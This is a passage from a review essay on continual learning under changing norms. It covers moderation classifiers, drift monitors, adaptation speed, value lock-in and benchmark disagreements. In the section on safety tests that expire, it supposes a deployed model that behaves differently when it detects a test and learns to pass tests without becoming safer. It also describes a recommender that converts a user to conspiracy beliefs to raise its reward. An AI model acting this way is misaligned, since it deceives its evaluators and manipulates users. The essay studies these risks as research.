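CaseLaw clearly adapted, but its lead over fine-tuning is hard to interpret because Lu and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the fine-tuned model on the new labels. The fine-tuned model's results look like those of a model that was not updated. A model that was right on about 77% of posts before a fifth of the labels changed would still be right on about 61%, plus any posts where its old mistakes happened to match the new labels. The fine-tuned model's recall was 65.6%. This comparison is rough because the recall average gives all four levels equal weight and the share of changed labels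 among the test posts may not be exactly a fifth.

The results also combine changed and unchanged posts, so they do not show retention and adoption separately. If a fifth of the test posts had new labels and CaseLaw was still right on about 84% of the rest, it must have given the new label to roughly 78% of the changed posts.

In practice, moderators would first have to find the cases that a new rule affects. Lu and colleagues suggest searching by keyword and by similarity to example posts, then checking the results by hand. Their benchmark already contained the new labels, so the experiment does not show how many cases this search would miss.

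Voting can make up for some of these misses. Suppose all 16 retrieved cases should have a new label, and moderators had a 30% chance of missing each one. If the misses were independent, the old label would win only about 3% of the time and tie about 5% of the time. By contrast, a model trained by replay on data with 30% outdated labels would give the old answer with 30% probability if it fit that data perfectly. But misses will probably cluster, because a search that overlooks one unusual phrasing will tend to overlook similar cases.

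A library also needs enough cases of each kind. When Lu and colleagues reduced theirs from 40,000 cases to 1,000, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 83.8% to 64.0%. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, recall on the worst-recognised label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. This could be a problem for a new norm, which starts with few decided cases.

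Relabelling works only if the frozen models already capture the detail the new rule depends on. If their summary of a calendar request left out whether the colleague gave permission, acceptable and unacceptable requests would look the same, and new labels could not separate them.

### Giving a classifier the text of the rule

A moderation system can also take the rule itself as input. In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduce a multilingual benchmark based on 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines about AI. They also train a classifier, BabelGuard-7B, that can receive one or more rules along with the text it judges. The classifier outputs whether the text is safe in general, whether it breaks a supplied rule, which rule it breaks, and why.

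Zhao and colleagues simulated a policy update by training the classifier on 90% of the rules, then on the rest along with about five examples for each earlier rule. The updated classifier scored an F1 of 0.97 on simple requests for both old and new rules. Because the update changed the weights and used replay, it does not test whether a system can adapt through the rule text alone. It also added rules without reversing any. The experiment does not directly measure forgetting, because it compared old rules with new ones after the update rather than old rules before and after it.

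Another of their tests isolates the effect of giving the classifier the text of the relevant rule. They tested the pre-update classifier on the 10% of rules it had not yet trained on, with and without that text. The table compares these F1 scores with those of the fully trained classifier on the whole benchmark.

| Text to judge | New rules, no text | New rules, with text | Fully trained, no text | Fully trained, with text |
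|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple requests | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Requests in a professional disguise | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Answers from a language model | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

Giving the classifier a rule's text helped more when it had not trained on that rule, but did not fully make up for the missing training. The text also reduced how often the classifier wrongly flagged safe requests, from 16% to 9% on simple requests.

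When a norm isn't written down, a system has to infer it. The self-evolving agents had to work out from success and failure alone when to ask for clarification. The models that Wynn and colleagues tested had a similar task and picked up irrelevant habits along with the hidden rule. If a company writes down its calendar rule, the assistant doesn't have to infer it, but still has to recognise which requests the rule covers.

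### Conflicting rules and old habits

A list of rules does not settle what to do when two of them conflict. BabelGuard-7B handled three to six rules at once well, with an F1 of 0.96 on simple requests, but it only had to identify which rule a text broke. Chaput and colleagues give the example of a drone that can stop only one of two missiles, one heading for a hospital and the other for a military building. A rule to protect lives and a rule to protect the country's defences then require different actions.

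An earlier system, Ethicaa, ranks its ethical principles by priority. It discards the actions that its most important principle rules out, then applies the next principle, and continues until one action remains. A company could rank its rules by date, so that the latest handbook takes precedence. But a new general rule might then override an older exception that the company meant to keep, such as letting assistants see their managers' calendars.

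What a model learned in training can also conflict with a written rule. BabelGuard-7B scored 0.95 on simple requests without seeing any rule, which means that much of its judgement comes from training. Zhao and colleagues did not test it with a rule that allows something its training treats as unsafe. Given such a rule, it might correctly report that the text breaks no supplied rule but still call it unsafe.

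After practice on the first workflow, GEPA's tool-using agent still acted without asking for clarification in about 70% of the cases where it should have asked. It is unclear whether the model failed to follow its instructions or GEPA wrote them badly.

### Noticing a change that nobody announced

A company knows when it rewrites its own rules, but users of a platform can invent coded insults or choose new targets without warning. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, argue that a monitor of overall change can miss shifts of this kind. Their global monitor compares how often short sequences of characters appear in an earlier batch of posts and a new one. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 for distributions with nothing in common:

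distance = √( ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) )

P and Q are the two distributions, M is their average, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

In a hypothetical example, attacks on a social group rise from 1% of posts to 2%. Even if the additional attacks shared no character sequences with other posts, the distance would be only about 0.07. Real posts share most of their sequences, so the distance would be much smaller. A monitor that counts only attacks on social groups would show the doubling.

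DriftGuard therefore adds four kinds of monitor to the global one. They track attacks on social groups, the model's uncertainty, how much toxic content it predicts, and how much toxic content it misses. The five kinds produce seven measurements, each with its own threshold, and crossing any threshold triggers an update. This makes the system sensitive but also increases false alarms. If each measurement gave a false alarm in 1% of batches, independently of the others, about 7% of batches would trigger an unnecessary update.

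The update trains small LoRA matrices and the classifier's output layer on selected recent posts. The target mix is 35% toxic posts the model is likely to miss, 25% high-risk posts about social groups, 25% harmless posts it is likely to flag, and 15% posts it is uncertain about.

On later comments from the Civil Comments dataset, this raised recall on toxic comments from 84.5% to 87.8%. On DynaHate, a collection of hate speech designed to be difficult for classifiers, recall rose from 71.1% to 85.2%. Xin and colleagues report that the more specific monitors detected risks that the global monitor alone missed. But the DynaHate experiment moved the model to a different dataset, so it is weaker evidence about gradual change on one platform.

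Most of these monitors would miss a reversed norm. The monitors of text, uncertainty and predicted toxicity use only the posts and the model's outputs, which need not change when the norm does. The monitor of missed toxic content could detect that some posts had become unacceptable, but only after people had labelled recent posts under the new norm. None of the monitors counts harmless posts that the model wrongly flags. If a platform introduced exemptions like those in the CaseLaw experiment, its moderation system could keep removing acceptable posts without triggering an update.

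## How quickly should an AI system follow a changing norm?

When nobody announces a new norm, a system has to infer it from what people do or approve of, and these signals are noisy. Adapting quickly shortens the time the system spends applying an outdated norm, but it also makes the system respond to signals that don't reflect a lasting change.

### Speed and noise

As an invented example, suppose that the company never wrote down its calendar rule. Each week, staff rate how acceptable it is to show a colleague's calendar without permission, from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (acceptable). The assistant keeps an estimate m and moves it a fraction r of the way towards the latest average rating, o:

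m_new = m + r(o − m)

After a sudden change in the norm, each weekly update closes a fraction r of the remaining gap between the system and the new norm, so (1 − r)ⁿ of the original gap is left after n weeks. Closing 90% of the gap takes 22 weeks at r = 0.1 and 4 weeks at r = 0.5.

A higher r also lets in more noise. Suppose the ratings vary randomly from week to week with variance σ². Each update multiplies the variance already in the estimate by (1 − r)² and adds r²σ². These effects balance when the estimate has a variance of

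σ² × r/(2 − r)

The noise variance of the estimate is about 0.05σ² at r = 0.1 and 0.33σ² at r = 0.5. The tracker with r = 0.5 catches up in less than a fifth of the time, but its estimate has more than six times the noise variance.

The best update rate, r, depends on how fast the norm is moving. If the norm moves by v each week, the estimate trails it by v/r, and the average squared error is (v/r)² + σ²r/(2 − r). With σ = 1 and v = 0.01, a slow tracker (r = 0.1) has an error of 0.06, compared with 0.33 for a fast one (r = 0.5). If v rises to 0.1, the fast tracker does better, with an error of 0.37 compared with 1.05.

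Organised pressure is harder to handle than random noise. Suppose the estimate starts at 1, the assistant shows calendars while the estimate is above 0.5, and a campaign pushes the average rating to 0 for three weeks. At r = 0.5 the estimate falls to 0.13 and the assistant changes its behaviour. At r = 0.1 the estimate falls only to 0.73, so the behaviour stays the same. But at r = 0.1 the assistant would also take seven weeks to respond to a genuine change of the same size. No value of r can distinguish the campaign from a genuine change, because the ratings are identical.

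### When the assistant also influences people

In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, assistants learn people's values and also influence them. As described earlier, E is the set of values that best suits society at a given time. Each user holds values V, and the user's personal assistant keeps a model M of those values. The assistant updates M in the same way as the tracker above:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

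Here λ is the AI learning rate. Four things change the user's values at each step: random exploration, a pull towards the average of the user's neighbours, a pull α(M − V) from the assistant, and a pull w(E − V) from experience of the world.

Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but acknowledge that this use of the term is not standard. In the equations, α is how strongly the assistant draws users back towards its record of their past values. A high α therefore means that the assistant influences users strongly, which is different from doing what they want.

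Some of the results are analytical. For one user and one assistant, with E moving at a constant speed v and no random exploration, the two lags settle at

user's distance behind E = (v/w)(1 + α/λ)

assistant's distance behind the user = v/λ

With the paper's default values (w = 0.05, α = λ = 0.1), the user is 40 steps behind E, compared with 20 without the assistant's pull. Raising α to 0.5 increases the lag to 120 steps. The distance between the assistant and the user does not depend on α, so a user who checks only how well the assistant matches their own views cannot tell that both are falling further behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this kind of situation a trust trap.

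They also prove that, in this setting, increasing α always increases the total error. This follows closely from their assumptions, because the assistant learns about E only through the user and so can only pull the user towards the past. An assistant that told its user about a new norm would arguably increase w instead, but the basic model doesn't include this effect.

Other results come from simulations of 1,000 user-assistant pairs. One experiment applied a sudden shock that moved E by 0.8 units and measured recovery time, the number of steps until average wellbeing returned to 90% of its level before the shock. Recovery took longer as α rose. When the simulations varied both α and λ, recovery time rose sharply where α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1.

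The paper shows recovery times only in charts, but they can be estimated from its equations. The table shows how many steps a user would need to close 90% of the gap after a single jump in E, with w = 0.05 and no random exploration.

| Alignment strength α | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| 0.1 | 154 | 98 | 56 |
| 0.5 | 530 | 287 | 93 |

These times change smoothly, so 0.25 and 0.1 probably reflect the set-up of one experiment and not a general threshold.

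The simulations also look more alarming than the equations. In a 150-step run with a larger shock at step 30, a population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with α = 0.5 stayed far from the new optimum and kept using its assistants. Tomašev and colleagues describe the second population as trapped, but they also prove that the effects of a shock always die away in the basic model. With the default values of w and λ, the equations predict that 37% of the gap would remain at the end of the run and would still be shrinking, so a longer run might have shown a slow recovery.

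In an extension of the model, society's norms also follow what people currently value, so people who change slowly also slow the norms they are trying to catch up with. If norms follow people's values at the same rate w at which individuals learn, norms move at one half the speed of outside pressures without any pull from assistants, one third when α = λ, and one seventh when α = 5λ.

One proposed remedy is to lower α and raise λ whenever the user is far from E. In a simulation, lowering α alone left M near the old norm, so M pulled the user back toward that norm once α recovered. Raising λ as well largely prevented this. However, a real assistant does not know E, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that it would need a substitute signal.

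The model simplifies by assuming that everyone has an assistant, that all pairs share the same settings, that values respond in proportion to each pull, and that no generation replaces another. The most important assumption for the question of speed is that E is always the right direction to move in. Tomašev and colleagues point out that attachment to earlier values could protect people if, for example, society were eroding human rights.

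### The danger of holding on

Value lock-in occurs when one set of values becomes dominant and very hard to change. Tomašev and colleagues draw on two philosophers to explain why lock-in matters even for one person. L. A. Paul argues that some experiences change people's values in ways they could not have foreseen. Richard Pettigrew argues that a rational choice should give weight to a person's past, present and expected future values. An assistant that learns only from a person's past gives no weight to their future values.

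*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models how a group could become locked into a false belief. One AI and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown quantity, and each user makes noisy measurements of it. The AI combines the users' beliefs, giving each a weight a. Each user then adds the AI's answer to their own evidence with weight b, unaware that it already includes their own belief. Each round trip through the AI multiplies this recycled confidence by (N − 1)ab. Everyone's estimate converges on the truth unless that product exceeds 1, in which case recycled confidence outgrows new evidence and the group settles on a false value. With 100 users, this happens if a and b are both above 0.1, though Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

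The paper also reports simulations in which GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. On each of four contested topics, the simulated people's opinions converged near one end of the range after repeated consultations. The same model played everyone, so its tendencies may explain some of the convergence.

The evidence from real users is weaker. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of WildChat conversations and measured the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. After they controlled for differences between users, the results on all six measures still pointed to a loss of diversity after version changes,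 but only two were statistically significant. They do not know why the drops occurred. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) also describes a feedback loop that makes expression more uniform.

The two models have opposite implications for how much an AI should learn from its users. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, faster learning reduces lock-in because it replaces an outdated record, but in Qiu and colleagues' model, giving more weight to users' beliefs makes lock-in more likely because the AI feeds those beliefs back to users as if they were new evidence. In both models, lock-in gets worse when the AI has more influence over its users, so limiting that influence looks like a safer recommendation than any particular learning speed.

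### The danger of following

An AI that adapts to whatever people currently want may have an incentive to change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who does not want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe them. The first such recommendation scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones. A system that maximises the total score will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

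Serving Bob's initial preferences avoids this outcome if he starts as a sceptic. If he starts as a believer, the system keeps him a believer and even pushes him back if he changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Regularly relearning his preferences may not help, because a locked-in Bob would ask to stay as he is.

AI has changed people's opinions in experiments. Tomašev and colleagues cite one in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views. In another, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The second result suggests that banning all AI influence would be a mistake.

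Even an honest attempt to measure a norm can affect the result. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people often construct preferences while answering questions about them. They cite a classic experiment in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they read its survival rates than when they read the equivalent death rates. In the calendar example, the weekly rating could shift because someone reworded the survey.

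### Judging whether a new norm is better

Speed would matter less if a system could recognise which changes it should follow. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose evaluation of the AI's behaviour should count.

| Whose evaluation counts | Main objection |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards the AI for making people easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Ignores objections from before the AI influenced them |
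| The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| What the person would have thought without the AI | Rules out help in improving on that course, and can still reward influence |
| The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | May permit almost no action |
| The person's at each moment, looking one step ahead | Makes the AI less capable, and can still favour clickbait |
| One privileged set of preferences | Someone has to choose it |
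| Every set of preferences the person could come to have, none of which may rate the result worse than inaction | One dissenting set may permit only inaction |

Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, is an example of a privileged set. The last rule, which Carroll and colleagues propose, avoids having to choose such a set. It requires unanimity, which protects people from bad changes by favoring the existing norm. But if a company applied the rule to all its staff, a single employee who preferred open calendars could block the new norm.

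Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight rules either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without a settled theory.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) look for reasons that would make one norm better than another. They argue that a ranking of preferences cannot provide such reasons because it does not record why people hold those preferences. In such a ranking, society's rejection of slavery would look like an arbitrary change of taste. Written principles such as "be helpful" record more, but they do not specify how to interpret them in a new case or what to do when they conflict.

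They collect several possible tests from moral philosophy:

- The new value corrects an error or omission in the old one.
- It explains when each of two conflicting values should take priority, as respect for the listener might do for honesty and tact.
- A new norm helps a group cooperate more reliably, with better results.
- People can justify it to each other with reasons that nobody could reasonably reject.

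The company's new calendar norm could pass the first test if the old one did not account for employees' privacy. It might pass the last test if the people who lost access accepted that reason. A campaign to change the ratings would not pass the tests just because it succeeded in changing them.

Moral Graph Elicitation, which Edelman and colleagues describe as an early example of this approach, tries to collect such reasons. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when making the choice, to get past slogans such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice".

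Kanwal and Tran focus on how values change. They consider an AI's influence acceptable if people's values stay coherent, people endorse the change on reflection, the change rests on sound knowledge, and there are limits on manipulation. They also want people to keep their ability to act under uncertainty.

The main difficulty with reflective endorsement is that influence can produce it. Bob would sincerely endorse his conversion once it was complete. Asking him before the change avoids this problem, but lets him block the change based on his old values. Sound knowledge is a more independent test, since one can check whether someone changed their mind because of false claims. But many disputes about norms don't depend on facts, and people can disagree about which results count as "better". A language model that interviews people can also influence them. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that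 work of this kind is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

These tests are still useful for deciding when to wait. If the company formally adopts a rule, the assistant has no reason to phase it in over 22 weeks. If the only evidence is a shift in ratings, the assistant could report the shift to a person and keep its current behaviour until someone has investigated the cause. This delays any change, which is a problem if the old norm is doing serious harm.

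### Safety tests that expire

Developers usually test a model before release and leave its weights fixed while people use it, so the test results describe the model in use. If the model learns during deployment, it gradually diverges from the version that was tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant that updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

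Even without an attacker, the assistant might learn how to exploit software flaws from legitimate security researchers. It might also find that users who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, and so refuse less often. Or it might learn to behave more cautiously when a request looks like a test. Refusals could plausibly weaken this way, because training on harmless data weakened them in the experiments described earlier. Constant retesting would help, but if the model also learns from the tests, it could get better at passing them without becoming safer.

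In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that this kind of learning had not yet reached frontier models at scale. It treated stored memories as a separate, easier problem because developers can delete a harmful document but cannot reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* makes a similar distinction between limited, readable updates and unlimited, opaque ones. It also warns that memories make pre-release tests less informative, because testers cannot easily reproduce months of accumulated experience. The self-editing agents in the previous section support this concern, because their behaviour changed sharply even though their weights did not. Readable memories are easier to inspect and filter, but agents could also copy them to one another more easily.

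Proposed safeguards include logging every update, separating the parts of a model that implement safety behaviour from those that learn, and automatically retesting a model when it differs too much from the version that passed. Developers might also check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals survive each update. The Initiative considers none of the policy proposals fully developed, and says the tools for tracking these mechanisms as a model learns do not yet exist.

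A limit on drift has to compare the model with the version that testers approved. Suppose an assistant refuses 99% of harmful requests before release, and each day's learning lowers that rate by 0.1 percentage points. An alarm that compares each version with the previous day's and goes off at a drop of 0.5 points would never go off, even though the refusal rate would fall to 89% after 100 days.

If a norm has changed, a limit on all changes in behaviour would also block the intended update. The limit should therefore cover only the unchanged cases and the harmful requests that the assistant must still refuse. Cases where the correct behaviour has reversed need a new test with updated labels. Someone has to decide that the new norm is legitimate before anyone writes that test.

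## Why do benchmarks disagree about which method is best?

A benchmark ranks continual learning methods under specific conditions, such as the kind of change, task order, starting model and budget. When researchers vary these conditions, the ranking often changes. Some of the disagreement comes from chance or unequal treatment of the methods, and the rest is real, because a method can handle one kind of change well and fail on another.

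### How many answers change

In an invented example, a company tests a frozen assistant and two updated ones after a norm change. The cautious updated assistant keeps 98% of its answers on unchanged cases and adopts 60% of the new answers on reversed cases. The bold one keeps 90% and adopts every new answer. The table gives the accuracy of all three on the updated labels.

| Assistant | 5% of cases reversed | 50% of cases reversed |
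|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 95.0% | 50.0% |
| Cautious | 96.1% | 79.0% |
| Bold | 90.5% | 95.0% |

The bold assistant comes last in one test and first in the other, although its retention and adoption are the same in both. It scores higher than the cautious assistant once the norm change reverses more than a sixth of the cases. A method can therefore score 95% because it adapted well or because the norm change reversed few cases.

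Testers can estimate how difficult a change is before they train anything. In reinforcement learning, they can use change-induced regret proxy (CHIRP) metrics. Regret is the reward an agent loses by keeping its old behaviour after a change instead of switching to the best new behaviour. Measuring it exactly requires knowing that best behaviour, so a CHIRP estimates it from the differences between the old and new conditions. Regret is easy to count when requests are labelled. The frozen assistant, for example, loses 5 points in one test and 50 in the other. But regret doesn't measure how hard the new behaviour is to learn. The frozen assistant loses as many points on twenty reversals that follow one clear rule as on twenty scattered exceptions, although the exceptions are probably harder to learn.

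### What kind of change it is

*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO, four of its variants and two evolutionary methods under several kinds of change. The evolutionary methods do not follow gradients. Evolution strategies (ES) test many slightly altered copies of one network and move its weights towards the copies that did well. A genetic algorithm (GA) keeps an archive of the best networks and mutates them.

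The comparison covered 18 settings with simulated tasks such as balancing a pole, running and crossing a room. Each run had twenty stages, either twenty different tasks or two that alternated. Between stages, the experimenters shifted the agent's observations, reversed the effect of its actions or altered the environment. They scored each method by its learning accuracy minus its forgetting, and counted a clear win only if a method of one type, evolutionary or reinforcement learning, significantly beat every method of the other type. ES had a clear win in eight settings, and no reinforcement learning method had one. The GA learned new tasks best in ten settings but forgot more than ES in all 18.

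Action reversal is the closest of these changes to a reversed norm, because the agent sees the same situation but needs a different response. On two control tasks, ES learned only one of the two action orderings. After the switch, its altered copies all did about equally badly, so it had no direction in which to improve. The GA was the only method that fully learned both orderings, though it had to relearn after each switch. On a simulated running robot, the reinforcement learning methods scored higher than either evolutionary method. They also scored higher when the task never changed, so their lead reflects general ability rather than adaptation.

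An evolved population contains many networks, so the result also depends on which one researchers test. Nisioti and colleagues tested a network built from the average of the population's weights. On one exploration task, rewarding novel behaviour helped the GA find the new solution after 57% of switches instead of 11%, but this gain appeared only in the population's best member, not in the averaged network.

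Even two versions of the same method can rank differently on different benchmarks. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) introduces a method that adapts a system without changing the model's weights. On a stream of text tasks, a version that favours plasticity averaged 76.1% at the end, compared with 70.7% for one that favours stability. On a stream of multimodal tasks, the stability version was slightly ahead, with 68.9% compared with 68.0%.

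### Which weights can change, and in what order tasks arrive

A tester who freezes part of a network restricts both learning and protection. If g is the gradient on the new task, r is the gradient of the term that protects old behaviour, and λ is the weight on that term, each training step becomes

θ_new = θ − η P(g + λr)

where P sets the entries for frozen weights to zero. Methods differ in r, so they can lose different amounts when P removes part of it.

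Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026) tested how much this matters in *Same Methods, Different Rankings*. They trained an 18-layer image network with five methods, updating either all eight of its blocks of layers or only the last one, two, three or six. One of the methods was Synaptic Intelligence (SI), which, like EWC, penalises changes to important weights. They used five image collections, with 11 task orders for each.

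Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The average τ between rankings at different depths ranged from 0.49 on Fashion-MNIST to 0.79 on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. Five methods form ten pairs, so if there are no ties, a τ of 0.49 means two or three pairs change order on average, and 0.79 means about one does. The table shows final accuracy on CIFAR100.

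| Method | Last block trained | Last six blocks trained | All eight blocks trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 63% | 79% | 80% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 62% | 79% | 80% |
| SI | 57% | 62% | 63% |
| Online EWC | 52% | 64% | 65% |
| GEM | 52% | 61% | 71% |

SI falls from third place to last and GEM rises from the bottom to third, but the top two methods keep their places at every depth. On Fashion-MNIST, the best method also changes. GEM leads DER by 97% to 96% when only the last block is trained, but DER leads by 96% to 91% when six blocks are trained.

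Depth may not explain all of these differences. Iordache and colleagues acknowledge that they did not retune the methods for each depth, so EWC had the same penalty strength whether it protected one block or eight. The network also started from random weights, so the frozen blocks had never learned anything, whereas developers usually freeze layers that have already been trained. It is also unclear which method "DER" refers to. The paper cites Dynamically Expandable Representation, which adds new weights, but elsewhere describes DER as replaying stored outputs, which is how Dark Experience Replay works.

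The order of tasks mattered too. On QMNIST, another set of handwritten digits, SI with three trainable blocks averaged 79%, with a standard deviation of 13 points across task orders. Learning without Forgetting averaged 99% and hardly varied. A study that used only one order could easily have found a gap of 7 points or 33 between the two methods. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* defines the learner's aim as the highest average performance over the whole stream. Damage to one kind of task lowers that average until the agent relearns it, so a task order that causes the damage early can lower the average more than one that causes it late.

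### The starting model and the training method

*PEFT-Arena* compares ways of fine-tuning a language model on mathematics or medicine. It measures plasticity by accuracy on the target subject, and stability by a general score averaged over tests of instruction following, factual knowledge and reasoning. The table gives both scores after supervised fine-tuning, target score first. Orthogonal finetuning (OFT) multiplies weight matrices by trained rotations, KeepLoRA is a version of LoRA designed to reduce forgetting, and VeRA trains only a few scaling factors.

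| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | Llama3.2-3B, maths | Llama3.2-3B, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 35.3 / 47.0 | 46.4 / 47.0 | 27.8 / 53.0 | 41.4 / 53.0 |
| All weights | 50.6 / 34.2 | 53.6 / 34.4 | 33.9 / 39.8 | 44.3 / 26.0 |
| OFT | 46.9 / 44.4 | 48.6 / 42.4 | 30.6 / 40.7 | 39.5 / 40.5 |
| LoRA | 42.5 / 39.2 | 47.9 / 36.1 | 24.1 / 36.6 | 38.3 / 28.0 |
| KeepLoRA | 40.5 / 43.8 | 45.6 / 47.1 | 15.2 / 40.7 | 41.3 / 39.5 |
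| VeRA | 39.4 / 47.3 | 28.5 / 47.0 | 28.8 / 46.8 | 40.7 / 48.9 |

*PEFT-Arena* concludes that OFT offers the best balance, and that seems right for Qwen on maths. But for Llama on medicine, VeRA and the model without fine-tuning both beat this version of OFT on both scores. VeRA would be a poor general recommendation too, since it lowered Qwen's medical accuracy by 18 points. It also trained only about a million weights, compared with 12 to 20 million for OFT, LoRA and KeepLoRA, so only those three are close enough in size to compare fairly.

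Even in a matched comparison, the size of the budget affects the result. With roughly 20 million trainable weights on Qwen maths, OFT's general score was 5.2 points higher than LoRA's, but with roughly 40 million the gap was 1.1 points.

The training method can reverse the ranking. When Llama was trained on maths with supervised fine-tuning, OFT had a higher general score than LoRA or training all weights. *PEFT-Arena* also tested GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and reinforces the better ones. With GRPO, OFT had the lowest general score, 50.0 compared with 52.2 for the other two. When Qwen was trained on maths with GRPO, the three general scores were within one point of each other and slightly above the original model's.

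### Memory, compute, tuning and chance

Two systems can store the same lessons and get different results. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested this with agents that repair code and save useful skills. It kept the skills, the decisions to accept them and the completed tasks the same, and varied only which later tasks could retrieve each skill. That difference alone determined whether a skill that helped with its own kind of task improved or harmed overall performance. Anyone comparing two memory systems therefore needs to know whether the systems differ in what they store or in when they retrieve it.

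Methods given the same total compute can also differ in how much they train each network. Nisioti and colleagues included a variant of PPO that trains eight networks in turn, so each network received an eighth of the updates that ordinary PPO made on a task. Fewer updates per network helped on the tasks where long training reduced PPO's ability to learn, but hurt on the running robot, where an eighth was too few.

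Tuning gives an advantage to the method that is tried with more settings. Suppose two methods are equally good at every setting, and chance varies each result with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 20 results will be about 3.7 points above the true average, and the best of two about 1.1 points above it, so a method tried with 20 settings would appear about 2.6 points better than one tried with two. Retesting the chosen settings on new tasks removes this advantage. Iordache and colleagues also cite work that found that common tuning procedures overestimate what continual learning methods can do.

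Training the same network twice rarely gives identical results, because the starting weights and order of examples depend on random seeds. Suppose one method is truly 1 point better than another and both vary by 2 points between runs. With three runs each, the worse method will have the higher average about 27% of the time. With 30 runs each, this drops to about 3%.

### When the test gets harder

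When a benchmark adds classes, a learner's accuracy can fall even if it forgets nothing, as with the random guesser described earlier. Michel and colleagues call this setup-induced forgetting. It makes it hard to compare a benchmark that adds classes at every stage with one that keeps the same classes throughout.

One remedy is to divide the learner's score by that of a reference model retrained jointly on all the classes so far. Suppose a learner scores 90% on two classes and later 60% on ten, while the reference model scores 95% and 75%. The learner's relative scores are 0.95 and 0.80. Its accuracy fell by 30 points, but the reference model's fell by 20 without any sequential training, so most of the drop came from the harder test.

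Joint retraining is a misleading reference after a norm change if it mixes old and updated labels. In the calendar example, the reference model would be trained on both the old and new answers to the 20 reversed requests. For the table, we assume that this model fits its training data perfectly and gives its most likely answer, choosing at random in a tie.

| Labels used for joint retraining | Reference accuracy on updated labels | Frozen learner's relative score | Exact learner's relative score |
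|---|---|---|---|
| Old and updated in equal numbers | 90% | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| Three old for each updated one | 80% | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Updated only | 100% | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With three times as many old labels as new ones, the frozen learner matches the reference model, which is supposed to show the best achievable result. The reference model is a valid comparison only if every example has the label now in force, including examples collected before the change. If a system must still follow the old norm in some contexts, the reference model needs the same context cue as the learner.

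### Three recent benchmarks for language models

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains six sequences of problems in which experience should help. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with misleading table names. Halfway through, the table names and data formats change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The other sequences involve a code base, radio signals, sales forecasts, disease studies and poker.

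The benchmark measures how much a system gains from experience by running it twice, once with its accumulated memory and once starting afresh on every problem:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.55 with memory and 0.40 without it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 0.15/0.60 = 25%. The benchmark also reports a normalised reward, which uses GPT-5.4's score without memory in place of the system's own.

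The choice between these two measures affects the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full conversation history came first on both, with a reward of 22.3% and a gain of 25.4%. The same model with a notepad it edits itself came tenth of 12 on reward (3.5%) but sixth on gain (18.2%). The overall leader did not come first on either measure in any of the six sequences, and four systems had the highest reward in at least one. ACE, which keeps a written playbook of advice, had the highest reward on the code base but came ninth overall. It was also the most expensive system, at $62.80 for a full run, compared with $7.60 for the cheapest.

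Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems, but their evidence is mixed. With GPT-5.4, the gain was 20.2% for the memory system Mem0 and 20.1% for the full history, at about the same cost. The full history had a higher reward, 20.1% compared with 15.1%, but the margins of error were 9.1 and 6.4 points.

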